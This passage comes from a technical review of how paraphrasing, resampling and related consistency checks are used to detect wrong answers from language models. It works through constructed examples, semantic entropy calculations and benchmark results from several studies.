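None of these uses repairs the document or instruction that caused an error. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) automates more of the work of finding and fixing the cause of an agent's error, using language models to read the run instead of using attribution scores. One model looks for signs that the user was dissatisfied, such as a correction. Another reads backwards from the agent's last response to find the earliest step that conflicts with what the user wanted. A third opens the files the agent relied on and proposes a change, which a person has to approve.

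On 60 synthetic failures with known causes, TRACE identified the right step 72.7 percent of the time, and its complete process led to an effective fix 82 percent of the time. The second figure can be higher because the third model can overrule the diagnosis. Opening the files raised accuracy from 33 to 83 percent in deciding whether to add missing content or correct existing content. The record of a run often doesn't show whether the agent overlooked a document or the document never existed.

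## Rephrasing a question and comparing the answers

An analyst has to know that an answer is wrong before tracing the error to its source. Conflicting answers to different phrasings of a question can reveal an error that repeating the same prompt would miss. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answered no all three times it was asked "Is 3691 a prime number?" and gave false divisors, such as 7 and 13. The model correctly answered yes when the question was "Is the number 3691 prime?"

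A full test has five steps:

1. Write several paraphrases of the question.
2. Discard any that change its meaning.
3. Run the model several times on the original and on each remaining paraphrase.
4. Group the answers by meaning.
5. Compute a score from the sizes of the groups.

The rest of the prompt has to stay the same, and each run needs a new conversation so that the model can't copy its previous answer. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can also affect the answer, so *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) ran each phrasing with eight random orders.

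### Writing paraphrases

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, developed an early version of the test for closed models that return only text. They had a model rewrite each multiple-choice question ten times under one of four rules: replace words with synonyms, change the structure, rebuild the whole question, or expand it with more detail. The model then answered each version with deterministic decoding, and they took the share of the most common answer as its confidence. If two answers are Athens and one is Paris, for example, the confidence is 67 percent. Synonyms and expansion worked best on average for the three models they tested, the largest of which was Llama 2 13B.

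Yang and colleagues did not filter the paraphrases, and some changed the question. One question was about which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food. The correct option was saliva, but the expanded version mentioned "enzyme secretion", and two of the wrong options named enzymes. On one set of science questions, Mistral 7B got 74 percent right in the original wording. Its most common answer was right for 60 percent after expansion and 53 percent after rebuilding. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewordings destroyed the meaning. If so, part of the disagreement came from the paraphrases rather than the model.

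Later methods control how the wording changes and filter the paraphrases. Some also collect several answers to each paraphrase to separate the effect of wording from chance. Faghih and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1-mini to make one change at a time, such as reordering clauses or using a more formal tone, and discarded paraphrases that shared 80 percent or more of their words with the original. *perturber* (2026), a software service for rewording text, has separate settings for new vocabulary, new grammar, free paraphrase, and translation into another language and back. Translating through a more distant language changes the meaning more.

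Suppose the original question is "In what year did the Alder Street Theatre open?" (the theatre is invented). None of these paraphrases is safe to use, although they all look close to the original.

| Paraphrase | Problem |
|---|---|
| In what year did the Alder Street Theatre open after its renovation? | Adds a condition |
| In what year did the Alder Street Cinema open? | Changes the entity |
| In what year did builders finish the Alder Street Theatre? | Changes the event |
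| In what year did the present Alder Street Theatre building open? | Removes an ambiguity, if the theatre has had two buildings |

### Checking that the meaning is unchanged

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, published the criteria they gave to DeepSeek-V3, the language model that judged their paraphrases. A paraphrase passes only if it:

- adds no question, condition or information
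- changes no key fact, such as the task, an entity, a time, a place, a number or a relationship
- states the main entities and the aim of the question explicitly, though it may use similar words
- contains no long explanation or other irrelevant text

A paraphrase may change the style, sentence structure and word order. The judge first interprets the paraphrase, then checks for additions and changed facts, and gives a verdict of 1 or 0. The criteria rule out all four paraphrases in the table, but a judge could easily miss the problem with the last one if it doesn't detect that the original has two possible meanings.

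How much a filter has to catch depends on the model that writes the paraphrases. Yu and colleagues compared several of these models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One was their own Hallucination-R1, a small model trained to write varied paraphrases that keep the meaning but cause other models to make errors.

| Model writing the paraphrases | Share that kept the meaning | Diversity score |
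|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 0.90 |
| Hallucination-R1-3B | 87.5% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.0% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.3% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | 0.48 |

The two Qwen3 models almost always kept the meaning, but they tended to do so by making near copies of the question, which barely test the answering model. DeepSeek-V3's result may be too favourable because the model judged its own paraphrases.

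Human annotators were slightly stricter than the judge, DeepSeek-V3. The judge accepted 87.5 percent of Hallucination-R1's paraphrases, two other language models accepted 84 and 86 percent, and the annotators accepted 83 percent in a sample of 100 questions. These are overall rates, so they don't show whether the models and the annotators accepted the same paraphrases. The sample is also small enough that the gap between the judge and the annotators could be due to chance. If the gap is real, about one in twenty of the paraphrases the judge accepted is faulty. This matters most for strong models such as GPT-5, which failed after one paraphrase on only 6.2 percent of the TruthfulQA questions it had first answered correctly. Faulty paraphrases could explain part of that figure.

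Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write and judge paraphrases, and checked automatically that each paraphrase and its original implied each other. When they also required GPT-5's approval, agreement with human annotators on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 92.4 to about 97.7 percent. The share of questions whose majority-vote grade differed from the original grade barely changed for Llama 3 8B, from 13.7 to 13.1 percent. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent, so faulty paraphrases may have caused about a third of its apparent inconsistency.

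Some questions are hard to paraphrase safely. Choi left out fill-in-the-blank questions, questions longer than three sentences, and questions shorter than ten words, the last because small changes to a short question can easily alter its meaning. This would exclude the theatre question, which has nine words. An analyst with only a few questions can keep the short ones and check every paraphrase by hand.

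### Deciding whether two answers conflict

There are three common ways to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

| Method | Two answers match if | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Their text is identical, usually ignoring case and punctuation | Separates "1912" from "It opened in 1912" |
| Two-way entailment | Each answer implies the other | Separates "1912" from "3 May 1912" |
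| Model as judge | A language model says that they mean the same | Separates differently worded refusals to answer |

Entailment checks usually use a small classifier that estimates the probability that one text implies another. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), for example, puts two answers in the same group if this probability is above 0.5 in both directions. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where requiring entailment in both directions was too strict. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the year 1998 and sometimes the date 1 October 1998. The date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method treated the model as uncertain.

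Entailment can also group answers that differ in meaning. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs of answers that a small entailment model had matched and found that 8 percent of the matches were clearly wrong. On two sets of trivia questions, every agreement-based method became slightly worse at spotting errors when it used entailment instead of exact match.

The gap was larger for function calls, the structured commands that models use to operate software. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) measured the chance that a wrong call would get a higher uncertainty score than a right one. The chance was 0.75 with exact match and 0.60 with entailment, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The test covered only one model, but a plausible explanation is that a classifier trained on ordinary sentences may not recognise that two calls are equivalent when they run the same function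 with equivalent arguments.

A language model can judge longer answers more flexibly. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which such judges grouped short factual answers with about 94 percent accuracy. Most of the judges' errors involved wordy refusals, not substantive answers. For yes-or-no questions, the judge also needs to see the question, because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare question-answer pairs.

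When the answer is a name, number or year, the simplest approach is to tell the model to give only the answer and then test for an exact match. Comparing full sentences requires an entailment check or a judge, and an analyst can review a sample of the matches and mismatches by hand.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, it is

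$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The score is in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if ten answers have ten different meanings. Dividing by ln k, where k is the number of answers, puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1.

Grouping errors can change the score considerably. If ten answers all mean 1912 but three give the full date, putting those three in a separate group raises the entropy from 0 to 0.61.

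With access to log-probabilities, an analyst can weight each answer by its probability instead of counting all answers equally. The share of a group is then

$$p_c = \frac{\sum_{r \in c} p(r)}{\sum_r p(r)}$$

where r runs over the sampled answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counting worked about as well, so the score is also practical for closed models.

They used ten answers per question, as many later studies do. This is often too few for an accurate estimate because rare meanings may not appear. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that estimates from small samples were too low on average compared with estimates from 100 answers. Their correction builds on a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If ten answers fall into groups of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, three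 meanings have appeared only once, and the ecologists' formula estimates the total number of meanings as 5 × 10/(10 − 3), or about seven. No correction removes the error in every case, because an unbiased estimator of entropy does not exist in general (*SENECA*, 2026). Comparing scores is therefore safest between questions with the same number of sampled answers.

Taking more samples from one prompt does not show how the model responds to other prompts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 runs, so the semantic entropy of its answers was zero. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. Misleading context is a much stronger change than a paraphrase, but the result shows that 30 matching answers to one prompt do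 not guarantee the same answer when the prompt changes.

### Separating wording from chance

In this constructed example, a model answers five phrasings of the theatre question ten times each. Every answer is either 1912 or 1921.

| Phrasing | 1912 | 1921 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what year did the Alder Street Theatre open? | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The Alder Street Theatre opened in what year? | 10 | 0 | 0 |
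| What year did the Alder Street Theatre open? | 9 | 1 | 0.33 |
| What was the Alder Street Theatre's opening year? | 2 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Which year saw the opening of the Alder Street Theatre? | 1 | 9 | 0.33 |
| All phrasings together | 32 | 18 | 0.65 |

Someone who used only the first phrasing would think the model was certain of 1912, but the last phrasing usually produces 1921. Across all the phrasings, only 32 of the 50 answers agree.

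The pooled entropy of 0.65 combines two causes of disagreement: chance variation between answers to the same phrasing, and differences between phrasings. To separate them, we subtract the average entropy within a phrasing:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{0.65} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} H(p_j)}_{0.23} = \underbrace{I}_{0.42}$$

Here p_j is the distribution of answers to phrasing j, p̄ is the average of these distributions over all m phrasings, and I is the part due to wording. Wording therefore accounts for about 65 percent of the entropy.

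On average, two of the model's answers match 85 percent of the time when the question is phrased the same way (resampling agreement), but only 46 percent of the time when it is phrased differently (paraphrase consistency).

Even if wording had no effect, the five sets of answers would differ slightly by chance, and the formula would attribute about 0.04 nats to wording on average. To test whether a larger value could be due to chance, an analyst can shuffle the 50 answers among the phrasings many times and recalculate the value each time. A value as high as 0.42 would appear in fewer than one in a million shuffles.

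*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides up variance instead of entropy, which avoids having to sort answers into groups. Each answer is converted into an embedding. The total variance is then the average variance within each phrasing plus the variance between the phrasings' averages. If we score 1912 as 1 and 1921 as 0, this gives 0.068 + 0.162 = 0.230, so wording accounts for 70 percent of the variance.

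Neither calculation can separate the two causes if there is only one answer per phrasing. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) takes one answer to each paraphrase and treats the entropy of those answers as a measure of ambiguity in the input. If the model samples its answers, the entropy also includes chance variation.

Deterministic decoding avoids the problem. In the example, the model would probably answer 1912 to the first three phrasings and 1921 to the other two. One run of each phrasing would then be enough to show that wording matters, but it would not show that the model is less certain of its answer to the fourth phrasing than to the first.

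### How many paraphrases and answers to use

If the aim is only to flag doubtful answers, an answer to a new phrasing helps more than another answer to the same phrasing. Cox and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on a set of trivia questions and found that semantic entropy computed from six phrasings, with one answer each, separated right from wrong answers about as well as semantic entropy computed from 12 answers to a single phrasing.

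Measuring the effect of wording takes more repeats. Cox and colleagues divided 12 answers from Llama 2 Chat on the same dataset in different ways and calculated how much of the variance would appear to come from wording by chance alone.

| Phrasings | Answers to each | Measured share due to wording | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 38.0% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 4 | 40.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 3 | 46.3% | 33.3% |
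| 6 | 2 | 53.5% | 50.0% |

With two answers to each phrasing, the measured share is the highest in the table, but it is barely above what chance would produce.

A test with too few phrasings can miss an inconsistency. If 40 percent of reasonable phrasings change the answer, a random sample of five will include none of them 8 percent of the time. If only 10 percent do, a sample of five will include none of them 59 percent of the time, and it takes 29 phrasings to bring that below 5 percent.

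The choice of phrasings matters as well as their number, because near copies make a model look more consistent and paraphrases written to cause errors make it look less so. The second and third phrasings of the theatre question share more than 80 percent of their words with the original, so the word-overlap filter of Faghih and colleagues would discard them. The share of answers giving 1912 would then fall from 32 out of 50 to 13 out of 30.

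If a question counts as failed when the model fails on any paraphrase of it, the failure rate also rises with the number of paraphrases. In one test by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5 failed on 9.8 percent of questions with one paraphrase and 25.3 percent with five. Such a rate means little unless the report also gives the number of paraphrases.

For one important question, collecting ten answers to each of five to ten phrasings is a reasonable start. For thousands of questions, collecting one answer to each of five or six phrasings can identify the questions that need a closer look.

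The temperature should be the same for every phrasing and match the one at which people will use the model. A higher temperature increases disagreement due to chance. Cox and colleagues found that raising it made disagreement a better sign of error in GPT-3.5 but also made the answers less accurate. Paraphrasing brought the same benefit without the loss of accuracy. The model that writes the paraphrases can use a different temperature. Yu and colleagues used 0.7 to get varied paraphrases and deterministic decoding for the answers.

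### Ambiguous questions and unstable answers

Answers can also differ because the question has more than one meaning. Suppose the Alder Street Theatre opened in 1912, burned down, and reopened in a new building in 1921. Both answers would then be defensible, and the last two phrasings may have led the model to give the new building's opening date.

To find out whether a model's answers vary because the question is ambiguous, an analyst can write a separate question for each meaning, such as "In what year did the original Alder Street Theatre open?" and "In what year did the present Alder Street Theatre building open?", and ask the model several paraphrases of each. If the model nearly always answers 1912 to the first and 1921 to the second, the original question was ambiguous. If it still switches between the two years when the meaning is fixed, its answer is unstable.

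*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes an automated version of this, called Input Clarification, in which a model generates clarified versions of the question and the method combines the answers. Disagreement that remains once the meaning is fixed reflects the model's own uncertainty. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this remaining part "epistemic" uncertainty, but Cox and colleagues use that word for the part due to wording, so figures labeled "epistemic" are not always comparable.

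Automatic paraphrasing can hide an ambiguity, because a model that rewrites a question may settle on one meaning. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) avoids this by rewriting questions with fixed rules that don't require understanding them. When a language model paraphrased the questions freely instead, the measured uncertainty fell below its level for the unchanged questions. The chance of ranking an ambiguous question as more uncertain than a clear one also fell, from 0.708 to 0.637. It is therefore better to check the original question for ambiguity before paraphrasing it.

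## How well inconsistency predicts wrong answers

A disagreement score is useful only if wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. Researchers check this on questions with known answers.

### How to judge a detector

Suppose a model answers five questions and an analyst asks each one again ten times.

| Original answer | Share of repeats that disagree with it |
|---|---|
| Right | 0% |
| Right | 0% |
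| Right | 30% |
| Wrong | 10% |
| Wrong | 70% |

How well inconsistency predicts wrong answers is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher inconsistency score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. For example, two wrong and three right answers make six pairs, and if the wrong answer has the higher score in five of them and the lower score in the sixth, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gives 1.

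A detector can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that users can't read its scores as probabilities. If we treat agreement as confidence, the average confidence here is 78 percent, but only 60 percent of the answers are right. The expected calibration error groups answers with similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. With all five answers in one group, it is 0.18. Halving every inconsistency score in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.83 but raise the average confidence to 89 percent.

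Some studies instead report AUC-PR, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) against recall (the share of wrong answers that the detector flags). Random scores give an AUC-PR equal to the share of wrong answers in the test, which is 0.40 in this example. An AUC-PR of 0.75 is therefore good when a third of the answers are wrong, but no better than random when three-quarters are.

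### Detectors from 2023 and 2024

The simplest detector repeats the same prompt. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) reasoned that a model will repeat facts it learned in training, while details it makes up will change from run to run. They had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage on each of 238 subjects, mostly people, and then 20 more versions at a temperature of 1. A language model judged whether each of the 20 versions supported each sentence in the first passage, and the sentence's score was the share of "no" verdicts.

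Annotators found errors in 73 percent of the sentences, so random scores would have an area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) of 0.73. SelfCheckGPT reached 0.93, compared with 0.88 for the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. A version that uses an entailment classifier needs less compute and did almost as well.

In a harder test, which excluded passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely, the task was to find only the sentences with major errors. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.53, compared with 0.30 for random scoring. The score rose to 0.65 when the judge compared each sentence with the opening of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 versions. GPT-3's consistency with itself therefore helped predict its errors, but less than a reliable reference did.

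*Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) looks for direct contradictions by generating only one extra sentence for each fact it checks. In one example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955. The method reduced this to "He; was born; ..." and asked ChatGPT for a sentence that filled the gap, given the earlier text. ChatGPT gave 1960. A language model then judged whether the two sentences conflicted. Both dates were wrong, as Freeman was born in 1957.

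The method produced contradictions for 15.7 percent of GPT-4's sentences and 22.9 percent of those from Vicuna-13B, the weakest of the four models. When ChatGPT judged whether sentences contradicted each other, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 79 to 84 percent. This score measures only how well the judge recognises contradictions, so a false sentence that the model repeats does not count as a miss.

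A contradiction does not show which of the two sentences is false. In 63.1 percent of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false. If the original sentence was the false one in half of the remaining pairs, then the original was false in about 82 percent of all contradictions.

Neither method can catch an error that the model makes on every run. SAC3, developed by Zhang and colleagues, therefore also checks the model's answer against its answers to paraphrases of the question and against a second model's answers. Using GPT-3.5, they compared sampling ten answers to the original question with sampling one answer to each of ten paraphrases. Two of their four test sets contained only yes-or-no questions. One asked whether a number was prime, and the other whether a given US state had ever had a senator who attended a given college. The table shows the AUROC, with Guanaco-33B as the second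 model.

| Questions | Resampling | Paraphrasing | Paraphrasing plus second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 0.659 | 0.994 | |
| Senators | 0.561 | 0.997 | |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 | 0.870 |
| Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.772 | 0.772 |

The first two results make inconsistency look like a better predictor of wrong answers than it is. Every number in the first set was prime, so the right answer was always yes, and in the second set it was always no. A paraphrase that made the model say yes to every question about primes would detect all the errors in the first set, even if the model could not tell primes from other numbers. The gain of about 0.07 on the two ordinary question sets is a better guide. The second model helped on one of these sets and made no difference on the other.

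In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues published their test of semantic entropy in *Nature*. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored whether answers shared a meaning. They limited their claim to "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The method does not cover errors that a model makes consistently, for example because its training data were wrong.

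### Adding a neutral sentence

A more recent method keeps the question's wording but adds a sentence before it, on the same topic, that has no bearing on the answer. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) call this cross-contextual consistency, or C3. For example, they began a problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace with "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." They collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how far apart the two sets were.

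In August 2026, C3 was compared with resampling, paraphrasing and self-reported confidence, in which the model states how sure it is. The table shows the average AUROC over 16 models.

| Benchmark | C3 | Resampling | Paraphrasing | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (facts in long texts) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
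| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| MMLU (school statistics) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

C3 had the highest AUROC on all six benchmarks, averaging 0.04 above resampling. Paraphrasing was always slightly worse than resampling, and self-reported confidence was close to chance on every benchmark. AUROC varied more between benchmarks than between methods, and on school statistics even C3 was only a little better than chance.

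The methods differed more in calibration. On SimpleQA, where most models fail most of the time, the calibration error was 0.17 for C3, 0.39 for resampling and 0.41 for paraphrasing. Models often repeated the same wrong answer, so agreement greatly overstated their accuracy.

C3 measures the distance between two sets of answers, one given with the extra sentence and one without it. In theory, a model that split evenly between the same two answers in both sets would count as perfectly consistent. With only 30 answers in each set, the two splits would still differ by chance, which may partly explain why C3 works for such cases.

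### Asking about each fact

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConFactCheck, a method that checks an answer one fact at a time. It picks out names, dates and numbers, writes a question about each and has the model answer it. For example, if an answer states that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006, one question is about the years, and a reply of 1978, 1986 and 2022 reveals the error. Even when a reply matches, the method flags the fact if the five most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

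In November 2025 they compared this with SelfCheckGPT and the paraphrasing part of SAC3 on two small models. The values are AUC-PR.

| Questions and model | Resampling, 20 answers | Paraphrasing, 5 answers | ConFactCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
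| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| WebQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| WebQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

ConFactCheck ranked first, equal first or second in every row and averaged 3.8 model calls per answer. On Llama it took 9.5 seconds, compared with 13.4 for SelfCheckGPT and 15.5 for SAC3. But SelfCheckGPT scored higher on the GPT-3 biographies, with 0.92 against ConFactCheck's 0.86 when Llama did the checking. The share of wrong answers in each row is missing, so it is hard to say how far the lower values are above chance.

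Checking every fact can also flag an answer for an error in a detail the question didn't ask about. One model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it was built in 1952, several decades too late. ConFactCheck flagged the answer, which counted as a false alarm because the name was right.

### When paraphrasing beats resampling

Paraphrasing beat resampling on all four of Zhang and colleagues' test sets. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, six phrasings with one answer each did as well as twelve answers to one phrasing. But paraphrasing did worse than resampling on all six benchmarks in Wu and colleagues' comparison, and in five of the six rows above.

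These results can all be correct, because paraphrasing has two opposite effects. A new wording can elicit a different answer when the original wording produces the same error every time. But a paraphrase that changes the meaning can make a right answer look inconsistent. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak results of paraphrasing to such changes. Which effect is larger depends on how many errors depend on the wording and how good the paraphrases are. The prime and senator questions are an extreme case of errors that depend on the wording.

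The comparison by Gupta and colleagues also gave resampling four times as many answers as paraphrasing, following the settings in the original papers. SAC3 requires writing paraphrases and judging whether two answers agree, and small models may be worse at both. Paraphrasing is therefore most promising when the analyst can check the paraphrases, uses as many answers as resampling would, and suspects that the question's wording leads the model to make a particular mistake.

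### Errors that stay the same

The July 2026 results of Faghih and colleagues can be used to estimate how many wrong answers a rephrasing test can never catch, because they show separately how often a model's grade varied when its original answer was right and when it was not. In the table, "varied" means that at least two phrasings received different grades. "Lost" means that the original answer was right but the majority vote over phrasings was not, and "recovered" means the reverse. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

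| Model and questions | Right at first | Right answers that varied | Other answers that varied | Right answers lost | Other answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.8% | 55.3% | 48.6% | 21.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 52.3% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 13.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 22.7% | 54.2% | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 33.9% | 42.1% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
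| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 25.9% | 36.2% | 1.9% | 22.4% |

On TruthfulQA, 46 percent of GPT-4.1's answers that were not correct received the same grade under every phrasing. Some of these were refusals rather than errors. Two different wrong answers also receive the same grade, so comparing the answers themselves would show more variation.

On GSM8K, which has no separate grade for refusals, about 64 percent of GPT-4.1's wrong answers stayed wrong under every phrasing. This figure is based on fewer than 60 answers, some of which may have been counted as wrong because of mistakes in the answer key.

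If a user flagged every answer whose grade varied, they would flag 30 out of 100 TruthfulQA answers from GPT-4.1, and 13 of those would not be right. Of the 70 unflagged answers, 11 would not be right. The chance that an answer is not right is therefore 43 percent if it is flagged and 16 percent if it is not, compared with 24 percent overall.

If v_w is the share of wrong answers that vary and v_r the share of right ones, the AUROC of this simple rule is

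$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + v_w - v_r}{2}$$

This gives 0.66 for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 for GPT-3.5. For Llama 3 8B it gives 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, because the right answers varied more than the others. A detector that also used the amount of variation could do better, but the stable errors would still limit it. Even if it gave every varying wrong answer a higher score than every right one, its AUROC could not exceed

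$$v_w + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - v_w)(1 - v_r)$$

because a stable wrong answer ties with every stable right one and loses to every right one that varies. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, the limit is 0.72.

Resampling misses stable errors too. When Zhang and colleagues tested sets that contained only wrong answers, resampling caught 48.2 percent of the errors about primes and 29.6 percent of those about senators. Paraphrasing caught 93.2 and 97.0 percent, but the same doubt about questions that all have the same right answer applies here.

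### Right answers that vary

Models can also be inconsistent on problems they answer correctly. GPT-4.1 gave the right answer to 94 percent of the GSM8K problems in their original wording, but about a quarter of those right answers changed under at least one phrasing. Even so, the majority vote was wrong for only 1.9 percent. A single different answer is therefore weak evidence of an error, and the majority answer is a better guide.

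Sampling can also make a correct answer look inconsistent. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT answered a question about a senator correctly with deterministic decoding but gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature, so an inconsistency detector would have flagged the correct answer.

Faghih and colleagues suggest that a model which is right under at least one phrasing often has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it reliably. Guessing could produce the same pattern, because more phrasings give a model more chances to be right. They tested this by having models paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering them. Six of seven models gave more right answers, but only by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent and its wrong answers from 39.5 to 68.2 percent, mainly because it declined fewer questions. GPT-4.1's results are better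 evidence for hidden knowledge, since its right answers rose from 39.4 to 41.8 percent while its wrong answers barely changed.

Xu and colleagues found that even a right answer that never varies can change when misleading context is added. In January 2026 they proposed a score that predicts which of these answers will hold. It multiplies the model's accuracy on the question by the geometric mean of its accuracy on about eight related questions. Among questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly every time, they compared the 35 percent with the highest scores and the 35 percent with the lowest. After other agents argued for or hinted at a wrong answer, accuracy was 82.4 percent in the high-scoring group and 70.8 percent in the low-scoring group. But computing the score requires the right answers, so it can't detect errors in answers that nobody has checked.

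### Training models to be consistent

Developers can also train models to answer consistently. Choi fine-tuned models on paraphrased multiple-choice questions in RoParQ, and the small ones became about as consistent as much larger models that had not been fine-tuned. Yu and colleagues' model Hallucination-R1, which writes paraphrases that provoke errors, could supply harder training examples.

This might make inconsistency less useful as a warning, because a model could learn to repeat its errors. Whether inconsistency becomes less useful depends on which answers become stable. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and 24 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones vary.

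| Effect of training | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that vary | Right answers that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12 | 24 |
| Every answer becomes stable as it is | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the right answers become stable | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Varying answers all become right and stable | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the feared outcome, in which the model makes the same errors but inconsistency no longer signals them. In the third row, inconsistency becomes a more reliable warning. The last row shows that the signal can disappear even when training only reduces errors, because training removes the errors that a detector could have caught and leaves only those it would miss.

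Training on known right answers makes the outcome in the last row more likely, at least for similar questions. Training a model to match its own usual answer makes the outcome in the second row more likely. Choi's measure of consistency can't distinguish these outcomes because it is the spread of accuracy across phrasings, which is zero whether a model is always right or always wrong.

Xu and colleagues used a target of the second kind. They first taught Qwen2.5-32B a set of 100 facts it had got wrong. They then trained a copy to give the same answers as this model when extra text came before the question. Under misleading context, the copy was right 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 30.9 and 33.4 percent for two ordinary training methods. The second stage doesn't use the right answer, so it would stabilise a wrong one just as readily. Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use the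 method to make a model keep giving false information despite evidence against it. They did not measure whether the copy's remaining errors became more stable.

Reasoning models offer some indirect evidence, because reasoning also makes answers more consistent. Faghih and colleagues ran six sizes of Qwen 3 on TruthfulQA with and without reasoning.

| Model size | Right answers that varied, off → on | Other answers that varied, off → on |
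|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 58.6% → 56.0% | 53.1% → 43.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 52.3% → 36.7% | 49.7% → 38.7% |
| 4 billion | 53.3% → 29.6% | 63.2% → 31.4% |
| 8 billion | 36.5% → 16.8% | 50.2% → 39.4% |
| 14 billion | 34.6% → 14.3% | 42.0% → 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 31.6% → 14.2% | 40.7% → 50.0% |

At five of the six sizes, the answers that were not right became more stable, as the argument implies. But in the three largest models, the right answers stabilised more, so the gap between the two columns widened and variation became a better sign of error. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of the simple rule rose from 0.55 to 0.68, although the last figure in the table rests on only about 50 answers. Wu and colleagues found a similar trend in the Llama and Mistral families, where C3 generally separated right from wrong answers better in larger models.

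This is evidence against the claim that more consistency always weakens the signal, but these models also became more accurate, and none was trained specifically to be consistent. A direct test would compare two measures before and after such training: a detector's AUROC on new questions, and the number of wrong answers that stay the same under every phrasing.

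## Checking answers to logically linked questions

A rephrasing test compares answers that should be the same, so it misses errors that the model repeats under every paraphrase. Questions whose answers should differ in a known way can reveal some of these errors. For example, if a model answers yes both when asked whether the Alder Street Theatre opened before 1915 and when asked whether it opened in 1915 or later, at least one answer must be wrong.

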